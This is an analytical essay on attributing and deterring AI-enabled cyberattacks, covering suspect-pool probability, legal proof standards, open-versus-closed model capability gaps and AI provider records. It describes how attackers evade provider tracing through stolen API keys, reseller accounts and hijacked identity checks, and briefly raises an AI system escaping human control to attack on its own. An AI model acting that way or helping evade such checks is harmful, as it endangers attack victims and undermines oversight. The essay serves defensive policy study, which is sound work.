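# Attribution and deterrence when only a few actors can deploy dangerous AI capabilities

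## What attribution and deterrence require

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack, with a stated degree of confidence. Governments care about it largely because of deterrence by punishment, which prevents an attack by making attackers expect to lose more than they would gain. The threat is not credible if the victim cannot tell whom to punish. Other kinds of deterrence need attribution much less. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) lists good defences, economic ties that make an attack harmful to both sides, and shared taboos, and argues that doubt about the attacker's identity hinders none of them.

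Attribution is harder when more actors could have carried out an attack. Nye contrasted nuclear weapons, which nine states possess, with malicious code, which almost anyone can write or buy. Recent AI models fall between the two. They can run long computer intrusions with little human help, but at first only a few companies control the strongest models.

Suppose that a power grid fails after an intrusion that an AI system ran from start to finish. Investigators would certainly prefer that only five actors in the world could have done it, rather than five thousand. Whether the smaller number would have deterred the attacker depends on what the victim must identify, how certain the victim must be, and whether only five actors still have the capability on the day of the attack.

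Here, a capable actor is a state, company, group or person able to carry out a given kind of attack. The suspect pool is the set of actors a victim has reason to suspect after an attack. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to many actors. Restricted access is the attempt to limit a capability to a few holders or vetted users through licensing, security, export controls or limited release. A leak is any route by which the capability reaches someone outside that group.

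### Model, operator and sponsor

Investigators of the grid failure need to identify the model (the AI system used), the operator (the person or group directing it) and the sponsor (whoever ordered or backed the operator). They can identify any one of these without the others. If they find the files of a freely downloadable model on a hijacked server, they know the model but not the operator, because thousands of people have the same files. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a careless hacker who edited his résumé on the server from which he launched his attacks. A résumé identifies the operator but doesn't show whether anybody paid him. An intercepted order from a ministry can identify the sponsor without revealing the operator or the model.

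An estimate that five actors have a dangerous capability should state whether it counts developers or everyone with access. If five companies have built a model that can bring down a power grid, and one of them rents it to ten thousand customers, the number of suspects may be closer to ten thousand than to five. Counting developers gives the correct number of suspects only when they keep their models to themselves.

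Linking an operator to a sponsor is also a legal question. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) distinguish technical attribution (tracing an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure) from political attribution (publicly accusing a state) and legal attribution (holding a state answerable). The acts of a military cyber unit count as the state's own. The acts of private hackers generally count only if the hackers follow the state's instructions or act under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice requires "effective control". Paying hackers, sheltering them or supplying their tools does not meet that standard. On that reading, a government that gave a criminal group access to a powerful AI model but no orders would not be legally responsible for the group's attack, though other rules might apply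 to providing the access.

### The deterrence condition

Punishment deters an attack when the gain, *G*, is smaller than the cost of the punishment, *C*, multiplied by the chance *p* that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker:

*G* < *p* × *C*

The chance *p* is a product of four others, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

*p* = detection × identification × willingness to act × ability to act

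Detection is the chance that the victim recognises an attack as an attack. A citywide blackout is hard to miss, but its cause may not be obvious. Nye quotes two scholars of attribution, Rid and Buchanan, who point out that even a minor outage could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something larger or an accident during reconnaissance. Identification is the chance of then naming the right actor. Attackers route their traffic through servers in several countries, work through proxies and mount false flags, attacks made to look like someone else's work. Many observers blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

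A government that has identified an attacker may still be unwilling to act. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the US government named North Korea but at first held back much of its evidence. Many technical experts doubted the accusation until a press leak suggested that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks. The leak reduced their doubts but also exposed the source, and a government that foresees such exposure may prefer to stay quiet. A government that is willing to act may still be unable to punish the attacker, since a suspect may live where no police force will arrest him, and a state already under heavy sanctions has little trade left to lose.

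The number of capable actors mainly affects identification, and the other three factors limit how much identification can achieve. The invented figures below set the gain at 10 and the loss from punishment at 100, so deterrence requires *p* to exceed 0.10.

| Case | Detection | Identification | Willingness | Ability | *p* | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.09 | No |
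| Better identification | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.144 | Yes |
| Certain identification, a more timid victim | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | No |

A shorter list of suspects might move a victim from the first row to the second, but it does not help a victim in the third.

These probabilities are the attacker's own estimates. As Nye observes, the attacker knows what it did but cannot be sure how good the victim's forensics and intelligence are. A victim's forensics may therefore deter more or less than their actual quality would justify, depending on what the attacker believes about them. The simple condition also assumes that states that stay out of the attack go unpunished. If a state expects to be blamed with probability *q* even when it is innocent, attacking adds only the difference to its risk. The condition then becomes *G* < (*p* − *q*) × *C*, so punishing the same state after every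 attack, whoever carried it out, does little to deter that state.

### Standards of proof

How much evidence a victim needs to identify an attacker depends on what the victim plans to do with it. Chen and colleagues list four broad legal standards, from most to least demanding: proof beyond reasonable doubt; clear and convincing evidence, which makes a claim highly probable; a preponderance of evidence, which outweighs the opposing evidence; and prima facie evidence, which suffices until someone rebuts it.

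Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice has required a similar standard, "fully conclusive" evidence, when one state accuses another of exceptionally grave acts.

Sanctions are subject to looser standards of evidence, because a government that freezes a hacker's assets or bars him from entry usually acts within its own legal powers and answers to no international judge. The European members of Chen's group hold that international law prescribes no particular standard of evidence for attribution outside courts. Their Chinese colleagues think that some threshold should apply before a state takes countermeasures or acts in self-defence, but concede that nobody has defined it. Australia's stated position is that it attributes "in its sole discretion", according to the cyber law guide published by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre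 in Tallinn.

Countermeasures carry more legal risk. A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily break international law, but that a state takes to make another state stop its own violation. The standard of proof is unsettled, although tribunals tend towards clear and convincing evidence, according to CCDCOE. If the victim targets the wrong state, its countermeasure is unlawful, even if the mistake was reasonable.

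The law arguably requires less proof for military force than for countermeasures, though one would expect it to require more. ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises a 2022 paper by the legal scholar Davis, who found that a state may act in self-defence on a reasonable attribution, even if it proves wrong, but may take countermeasures only if its attribution is correct. Davis proposed requiring a preponderance of evidence for countermeasures and the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence for self-defence. That fits what Chen and colleagues call the prevailing view, a sliding scale on which more severe responses require stronger proof. Governments also have a practical reason to want stronger proof before using force, since a mistaken strike could start a war that a third party had engineered.

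A small number of suspects is not enough by itself to meet any of these standards. If five suspects are equally likely, each has a 20 per cent chance of being guilty, which is too low even for a preponderance of the evidence, so the victim needs evidence that distinguishes one from the rest.

### Who has the capability in late 2026

A few American developers own the most capable models, and they also hold stronger ones that they have not released. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely kept their best systems behind services they control, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it feared misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since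 it began testing.

Chinese open-weight models trail them, and anyone can download and run these without the developer seeing how they are used. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it and a DeepSeek model 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

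Moonshot AI followed in July with Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. On a separate set of 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let attackers run any code they chose, while the strongest models did so for about 20.

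Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, came closer. Anthropic reported that the model turned software flaws into working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. The gap looks larger on longer operations. According to AsiaOne, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. The US standards agency NIST estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by around four months. *Open-weight models*, a running collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the lag at 6 to 7 months on a combined cyber index.

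Downloading such a model is not enough to let someone black out a country. The test networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. A real grid attack also requires hardware to run a very large model and knowledge of the target. The figure of five thousand in the opening question should therefore be read as the number of people who could carry out such an attack, which is much smaller than the number who have the files.

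### How long a lead lasts

Open models trail closed ones by months, and during that time only a few actors have a given capability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* documents one such period. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the firm's multi-stage attack benchmark. Closed models began to solve parts of it early in 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 was doing so by the summer.

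*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why such leads end and recur. Better chips and better algorithms keep cutting the cost of training a model to a given standard. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more actors afford a given capability (the access effect) and gives each actor better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore reach each new capability first and have often moved on to the next by the time others catch up.

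The access effect matters more for attribution. The leading developers may stay ahead indefinitely, but if a grid attack needs only a certain level of skill, every actor that reaches that level becomes a suspect. Some capability is almost always limited to five actors, but it is rarely the same one a year later. If anything, the model of Pilz and colleagues underestimates how fast capabilities spread, because it assumes that actors use only AI systems they train themselves. As they acknowledge, a developer that publishes a system's files spreads its capabilities immediately and permanently.

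Uren concluded in June 2026 that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". His evidence mostly concerned everyday hacking, for which older models already suffice. It is weaker for the hardest operations, where closed models still lead clearly. Developers can also slightly extend the period when only a few actors have a capability. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's files for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Moonshot went further in October and removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with a public release. The same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears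 Grow* (2026). Beijing has long promoted both open models and security, and in August Webster judged that it had not yet decided how to balance them (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

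## The case that fewer capable actors are easier to identify and deter

This argument began with nuclear weapons. In *After Proliferation*, a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the Harvard political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen asked how deterrence would work if several more states acquired the bomb. During the Cold War, so few states had the bomb that everyone would have known who was behind a nuclear attack. Governments could plan their retaliation in advance, and Rosen thought this had helped to deter a first strike.

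He then imagined a Middle East in which Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey all had nuclear missiles. American radars and satellites, built to watch the Soviet Union, might not distinguish an Iranian launch from a Turkish one. A bomb that arrived by aircraft or cruise missile would be harder to trace, and so would one launched during a conventional war, when ordinary missiles were already flying. A victim would struggle to retaliate if the bomb had "no clear return address".

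The number of suspects matters most in Rosen's discussion of terrorism. If an Islamist group had obtained a nuclear bomb in 2006, attention would have turned to Pakistan, the only Islamic state with nuclear weapons. Other states had them too, so singling out Pakistan relied on a guess about motive. If more Islamic states had them, Rosen expected retaliation to become nearly impossible unless the victim was willing to strike every suspect. He also expected secret transfers to become more likely, because a government tempted to give terrorists a bomb could foresee this difficulty.

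Terrorists would need a state's help to get a nuclear bomb because they cannot make the fissile material themselves. In Technology Review's *Nuclear Accountability* (2005), the political scientist Graham Allison pointed out that enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes billions of dollars and many years. He expected the United States to retaliate overwhelmingly if North Korea fired a missile at an American city, or if investigators discovered that it had sold al-Qaeda the bomb that destroyed one. If nobody could trace the bomb, the supplier might expect to escape retaliation.

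Rosen thought deterrence could still work with a longer list of suspects. He proposed regional networks of sensors, perhaps shared among several states, to track missiles and aircraft. Better evidence can make up for a larger number of suspects if the improvement is large enough.

### AI attacks that are harder to trace

Writers on AI fear that the evidence for identifying attackers will get worse just as the number of suspects grows. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), a study of companies with weak computer security, gives the most detailed account. Many such companies escape attack today because skilled hackers are scarce and some fear arrest. Intelligence agencies have identified many hackers from traces left by the people involved, such as a habitual way of building exploits, malware reused from an earlier attack, or the place where the attack started. Extradition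 treaties then bring some of these hackers to court. Governments also put pressure on hackers at home to avoid trouble with other countries.

AI could remove many of these traces. An attacker can have an AI system write a new exploit for each target, which leaves no familiar code. The system can work around the clock, so its hours of activity do not suggest a time zone, and its methods need not resemble its operator's habits. Asking which state stood to gain also helps less once private individuals can carry out attacks that used to require a state. When several attackers use the same AI agents, their traces may also converge, as *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) argues.

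The same systems allow people with little training to attack. Murphy and Stone conclude that more attackers will risk an attack. They doubt that hackers will keep holding back to avoid provoking a government, because it is hard to coordinate a large number of people and attackers often misjudge the damage they will do. The group allegedly behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages. Murphy and Stone limit their prediction to the near future because they accept that defenders will eventually have better records and new methods of analysis. The prediction is based on reasoning about incentives, not on data about how hackers decide.

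Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, raised the same worry about weapons more generally in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They believe that nobody could expect to get away with a nuclear attack on the United States, because satellites detect launches and nuclear forensics can help identify a bomb's origin. Allison is less confident of this. But they think AI might produce weapons that lack these safeguards, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and biological weapons with a long delay between release and effect. An attacker might also use AI to flood the investigation with disinformation.

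*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should manage advanced AI, warns that an attack of unknown origin could also start a war between great powers. In one of its examples, a hacker switches enough digital thermostats on and off every few minutes to create power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Such an attack now takes the skills of a state or a very capable team, but AI might put it within reach of individuals. If the power failed during a crisis between the United States and China, the American government would have to decide quickly whether China was responsible. It could rule out private groups more easily if none of them had the capability.

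Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", mainly because such people are unpredictable and hard to deter, whereas states can restrain one another with threats. If the plan worked, it would also leave a short list of suspects, most of them governments and large companies with a lot to lose.

Generous and colleagues are less hopeful about restricting access. They wrote in November 2025 that it seemed impossible for the moment, because safeguards on models break easily, open models are not far behind closed ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries release. The lag of a few months between closed and open models in 2026 supports their view. Their work therefore supports the claim that diffusion harms deterrence, but not that governments can prevent diffusion.

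### The suspect-pool calculation

The island problem is a standard way for forensic statisticians to work out how much a shorter list of suspects helps. Slooten and Meester (2012) review it in *Forensic identification*. Someone on an island commits a crime, and the police know that the criminal has a certain rare trait. They test one islander at random and find the trait. The chance that this islander is the criminal is one divided by the expected number of islanders with the trait, counting the criminal.

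A California case made the problem famous. Prosecutors told a jury that only one couple in twelve million would match the witnesses' description, and the jury convicted a couple who matched. The conviction was overturned in 1968, largely because of the faulty statistics. If twelve million other couples could have committed the crime, on average one of them would also have matched by chance, so the match would have left a 50 per cent chance that the accused were innocent.

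For an attack, let *N* be the number of suspects, all equally likely at the start. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one particular suspect is guilty than if any one of the others is. Each suspect starts with a probability of 1/*N*. The evidence multiplies the main suspect's share by *L*, and leaves the other *N* − 1 shares as they were. The victim's confidence is the main suspect's share of the new total:

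confidence = (*L*/*N*) ÷ (*L*/*N* + (*N* − 1)/*N*) = *L* / (*L* + *N* − 1)

A victim who wants to be 95 per cent confident sets this fraction to at least 0.95 and solves for *L*:

*L* ≥ 19 × (*N* − 1)

With 5 suspects, *L* must be at least 76. With 10,000 suspects it must be about 190,000, or 2,500 times as much.

| Likelihood ratio, *L* | 5 suspects | 100 suspects | 10,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
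| 1 (evidence fits everyone equally) | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 71% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 96% | 50% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 99% | 50% |
| 190,000 | over 99.99% | 99.95% | 95% |

A clue identifies an attacker more reliably when there are fewer suspects, because fewer innocent suspects match it by coincidence. Suppose the attacker used an unusual tool that one in a hundred innocent suspects also has. Among five suspects, four are innocent, and probably none of them has the tool. Among 10,000 suspects, about a hundred innocent ones have it, so the clue only narrows the pool to about 101.

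The victim needs evidence about 2,500 times as strong with ten thousand suspects as with five, whatever threshold it chooses; 95 per cent is just a convenient one. To show that a suspect is more likely guilty than not, *L* must exceed 4 with five suspects and 9,999 with ten thousand. For 99 per cent confidence, it must reach 396 with five and about 990,000 with ten thousand.

The extra work is much less than 2,500-fold, because the strengths of independent clues multiply. If each clue is ten times more probable when the suspect is guilty, investigators need two clues for five suspects and six for ten thousand. A good investigation might find six. But if AI weakens the clues, as Murphy and Stone expect, each might be only three times more probable when the suspect is guilty. Investigators would then need four clues for five suspects and twelve for ten thousand, so a short list saves more work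 when evidence is poor. This is the best reason to think that the number of capable actors will matter more for AI-enabled attacks than it has for ordinary hacking.

The formula probably exaggerates the advantage, though, because it assumes that all suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and real suspects are not. Slooten and Meester warn that a court could probably not rely on that assumption. Most of the ten thousand people able to attack a power grid would have no motive, and investigators would start with the few who had one. They would then need a likelihood ratio far below 190,000 to be confident, although still a higher one than if the other suspects did not exist.

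### Fewer attackers, and more cautious ones

Supporters of restricted access claim two benefits, which are easy to confuse. Fewer actors are able to attack, and each of those who remain is less likely to do so because the victim could identify it. The expected number of attacks in a year is the product of the two:

expected attacks = number of capable actors × average chance that each attacks

The number of capable actors would matter even if victims never identified their attackers, because a group that cannot obtain a dangerous model cannot use it, whether or not it fears punishment. This is the usual argument for nonproliferation.

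The effect on deterrence, that is, on each actor's willingness to attack, is less certain. A shorter list of suspects makes identification more reliable, which raises the chance of punishment that each actor weighs against its gain from attacking. This matters for actors with a moderate amount to gain, but changes nothing for those with so little to gain that they would never have attacked or so much that they would accept certain punishment.

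A fall in the number of attacks would not show that deterrence had improved. Even a fall in the average user's chance of attacking might only mean that restrictions had excluded the most reckless people. If a government kept a model from terrorists but let banks use it, the average user would be much less likely to attack, even though the banks were no more afraid of punishment than before.

In Rosen's argument about terrorism, if five states rather than one can supply a bomb, there are more possible suppliers, and each has less reason to fear that the victim will trace the bomb back to it. Each effect makes the other worse as a capability spreads. By the same logic, restricting the capability should leave fewer actors who could use it and give each of them more reason to fear being identified. The benefit depends on how many people the restrictions exclude and how much those who remain fear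 punishment.

### Watching, warning and questioning a few holders

A government can continuously watch five organisations, but not ten thousand. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to track the specialised chips that run advanced AI, much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that name each buyer, and buyers would report any resale. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. Satellites would look for undeclared data centres. The chips could report which country they were in and shut down if someone moved them. None of this would be practical if ordinary computers were enough to run the most dangerous models.

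When only a few actors hold a capability, a government can also address its threats to particular holders. After North Korea announced a nuclear test in October 2006, President Bush warned that the United States would consider any North Korean transfer of nuclear weapons or material to states or terrorist groups a grave threat, and would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for the consequences (*President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test*, 2006). North Korea therefore could not expect to avoid blame by letting someone else use the bomb. A government could give a similar warning to a state that controlled one of a handful of dangerous AI systems. If thousands of people had such a system, the government could only issue a general threat, and each of them might hope never to be found.

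After an attack, a victim with a short list of suspects can question all of them. The formula above assumes that investigators have examined one suspect and know nothing about the others. Suppose there are five suspects, and three of the four innocent ones open their records and clear themselves. Two suspects remain, and the likelihood ratio needed for 95 per cent confidence falls from 76 to 19. Clearing three of ten thousand suspects would make almost no difference. Narrowing the list this way works only if innocent suspects cooperate. An innocent government might refuse to open its records because they contain other secrets, so a refusal would be weak evidence of guilt.

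Companies that run their models on their own servers have particularly useful records. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a licensing scheme that would open the most capable systems only to vetted organisations. The provider would record each use so that it could be traced to an accountable party, and could withdraw access. But after a developer publishes a model's files, people alter them, combine them with other models and upload them again, and each step makes it harder to establish who is responsible.

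*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search such records. An investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference number, where the attacking AI agent will read it. The agent passes the phrase to the model it runs on, and the company hosting that model searches its logs from around that time to find the account that sent it. If a cautious attacker might filter out odd phrases, the investigator can instead use information the agent needs for its task, which the attacker cannot remove without making the agent less useful. An investigator who doesn't know which model the attacker used may have to ask every company that hosts one, which is feasible with five companies but much less so with hundreds.

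Searching a company's logs finds an account, which may not lead to the person who ordered the attack, and it does not work for models that attackers run on their own machines. The method also depends more on models being hosted than on there being few developers, since even a company with a million customers can search its logs if it has kept them.

### What the argument assumes

The victim must know who is in the pool of suspects. Someone who believes there are 5 equally likely suspects when there are really 50 will think that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 76 makes the main suspect's guilt 95 per cent certain, when the correct figure is 61 per cent. Large enrichment plants and test explosions help outsiders count the states with nuclear weapons. The holders of an AI model are harder to count because a copy is only a set of files. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies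 could protect those files from a rival superpower, and aim only to keep them from terrorists and disaffected employees. Even if their plan succeeded, a victim would have to consider states that had secretly stolen a model as well as the companies and states known to have one.

The victim must also be able to punish whoever is left. Restricting access should help, since a company has assets that a court can seize and a government has territory and trade to protect. But the remaining suspects could include nuclear powers, which many victims would not dare to retaliate against. Generous and colleagues add the possibility of an AI system that escapes human control and attacks on its own. A short list of capable actors may help to identify such a system, but threats of sanctions or prison might not deter it.

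Finally, the argument requires that nobody outside the pool can borrow the capability without the victim noticing. Otherwise the list of holders could leave out the attacker. Allison distinguished between a state that sold terrorists a bomb, which he saw as a clear target for retaliation, and one that lost a bomb to thieves, where he expected demands to lock down all nuclear weapons and materials. He could at least assume that the material had come from a state, because terrorists could not make it. AI models are also expensive to build, but an attacker can use one without building it or stealing its files, and a customer's stolen password may be enough to do so.

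## The case that records and intelligence matter more than the number of suspects

Investigators have identified many hackers even though thousands of other people could have carried out the same attacks. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much significant cyber activity has an identified culprit. If so, the quality of a victim's evidence matters more than the number of people who could have attacked it.

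The suspect-pool formula partly supports this view. A victim with 10,000 equally likely suspects can be 99 per cent confident of the main suspect's guilt if it intercepts an order to attack that would be a million times more probable if that suspect were guilty than if it were innocent. With five suspects and a clue only 10 times more probable if the main suspect were guilty, the victim can be 71 per cent confident.

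### How investigators identify an attacker

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty rather than a puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. They divide the work into technical, operational and strategic levels.

The technical level concerns how the attack worked. Investigators usually start with a trace such as a suspicious internet address or a file that matches known malware. They then work out how the attackers got in, what they searched for and which servers they used. Reused code links one attack to another only if the code is rare, and attackers can easily fake their working hours or plant foreign words in the code. Attackers' mistakes are often more revealing. For example, the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in a post asking for technical help,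 and that post gave an email address containing his real name.

At the operational level, analysts combine these findings with other intelligence and test competing explanations. They ask what preparation the attack required, whether an insider helped, and which political events might explain the timing and the target.

At the strategic level, senior officials ask who was responsible and why. They compare the damage with what the attackers probably intended and challenge the analysts' assumptions. If enough is at stake, they may have a separate team repeat the investigation. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, because investigators can learn from malicious code how an intrusion worked but rarely why someone ordered it. A victim may therefore identify the operator long before the sponsor.

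Progress at the higher levels depends on what intelligence officers call aperture, the range of sources they can use. When hackers broke into American defence and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators added intercepted communications and human informants to the digital evidence. They also checked old aerial images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan think only states can gather enough of this material to attribute the most sophisticated operations, so a company or a small country may depend on a friendly intelligence agency.

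Rid and Buchanan still treat the number of capable actors as relevant. Building the Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, required rare technical knowledge and probably a test on the same type of centrifuge. They thought few governments and no private groups could have managed this, which "drastically limited the number of possible perpetrators". The rarity of a capability can be good evidence of who was responsible, if the victim knows how rare it is.

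They would probably object to the suspect-pool formula, because they argue that no routine can calculate attribution and that mathematical precision can hide a lack of insight. That is a fair warning about the likelihood ratios above, which are invented, since nobody knows whether an intercepted order is a million times more likely if the suspect is guilty than if innocent.

Rid and Buchanan's own evidence has a different weakness. Almost all their examples come from reports that companies published, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. The examples show that investigators can identify skilled attackers, but not how often they do. Rid and Buchanan also accept that attribution suffers when investigators lack skill or time, or when the attacker is careful. The most convincing evidence they found usually came from an operator's mistake, and Murphy and Stone expect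 AI to remove many human traces.

AI has not removed all the mistakes that help investigators trace attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used AI to collect stolen passwords on a huge scale but left the address of his own server exposed inside a victim's systems.

### Costly attacks attract more investigation

Investigators cannot pursue every intrusion, so their effort usually depends on the damage. A company may ignore a breach that seems harmless, while a government will spend money and political capital on a serious one. In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the international security scholar Jon Lindsay based a theory of deterrence on this difference. A complex attack on a valuable target takes more planning and reconnaissance, and each step gives the attacker another chance to be exposed. The victim also has more reason to pay for a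 long investigation and to retaliate. Lindsay concluded that deterrence fails against most small attacks but works where the stakes are highest.

In the deterrence condition, the chance of punishment, *p*, therefore rises with the seriousness of the attack. Suppose that punishment means a loss of 100 for the attacker. A petty theft brings a gain of 2 and a 1 per cent chance of punishment, so the expected loss is 1 and the thief goes ahead. Blacking out a city brings a gain of 20 and a 50 per cent chance of punishment, so the expected loss is 50 and the attacker is deterred. Neither result depends on how many other people could have committed the act, unless their number changes *p*.

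Lindsay's theory would explain why small anonymous attacks are common and large ones are rare. But large attacks would also be rare if few people had the skill or the wish to carry them out, so their rarity doesn't confirm the theory.

AI weakens the part of the theory that concerns exposure. Anthropic describes one French-speaking hacktivist who used AI agents against 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and breached at least 14. A campaign like this used to need several people, any of whom might have made a mistake or talked. The other part of the theory still holds, because a government will investigate a long blackout more thoroughly than a stolen mailing list, however few people were involved.

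### Ability and motive

Thousands of people may be able to attack a particular ministry, but few of them want to. A restriction that greatly reduces how many people are able to attack may hardly change how many are both able and willing.

The value of a restriction depends on whether it excludes people who want to attack. Suppose that 10,000 actors can attack the ministry and 20 of them want to, and a new restriction leaves only 100 who can. If most of the 20 are foreign intelligence services, which can build, steal or buy what they need, perhaps 15 of them will be among the 100. The restriction has then cut the number of capable actors by 99 per cent, but the number who also want to attack by only a quarter. If investigators can rule out everyone without a motive, the likelihood ratio they need for 95 per cent confidence falls from 361 to 266. If the 20 were mostly amateurs and only two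 kept their access, it would fall to 19.

Restricting the strongest models may also do little to reduce the number of actors able to launch cyberattacks. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that ready-made hacking tools long ago let people with little knowledge launch attacks. It argues that most current AI systems, not only the most advanced, can now carry out attacks automatically.

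Motive may become more important as skill becomes less informative. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because criminals, activists and state hackers have begun to run similar campaigns with similar tools. It considers intent the main remaining difference between state and private groups. What the attackers stole may reveal their intent. A demand may also reveal it, since an attacker who wants a concession has to say what it is.

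Motive helps most when the target is unusual. A group that spends weeks stealing the designs of Ukrainian drones probably has an interest in the war. A gang that wants a ransom could have chosen almost any company, so its motive hardly narrows the search. Assumptions about motive can mislead. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to Shia activists in their own country. The investigators might assume Iran had ordered it, even if the evidence did not support that.

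### What an AI provider can record

When an attacker uses an AI model through a company's service, the company can collect evidence that the victim never sees. The attacker opens an account with an email address or phone number and pays for it. Some companies also check identity documents. The service can log the account's requests, the model's replies and the network addresses involved. Automated filters search this activity for misuse, and investigators examine what the filters find. The company can then suspend the account, warn the victims and refer the case to the authorities. Police can also request records themselves, and according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), such requests may cover conversation content as well as other account records.

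The records may begin before the attack, because people use AI to plan. They can also help identify the people involved. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. It traced another operation, a network of about 70 fake news sites, to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles.

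An attacker can break the chain by using a stolen account. Programs connect to a model with an API key, which works like a password and also identifies the customer to bill. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the usage appears to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month and mixed the requests with those of the legitimate owners. The provider's logs would at first have led investigators to an innocent customer, who might still have helped them find out how the key was stolen.

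Resellers also make it harder to tell who is using an account. Some buy or steal access, open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and pass on requests from their own customers. Anthropic found that Chinese AI companies had used such services for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. When it banned one set of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic still attributed the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, so a false account does not always hide its user.

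An identity check can fail even if the documents are genuine. One criminal group sent victims to a fake verification page that passed their details to the real one. The victims proved their identity, and the group took over the verified session. It also used bots to open accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and automated tools to get through the identity checks. A similar method could give an attacker a verified AI account in someone else's name.

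### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published study of such records is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched 13,873 actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm.

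Most of the accounts were used to prepare attacks with AI. Users of 560 accounts had worked on malware, while users of only 54 had used AI to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

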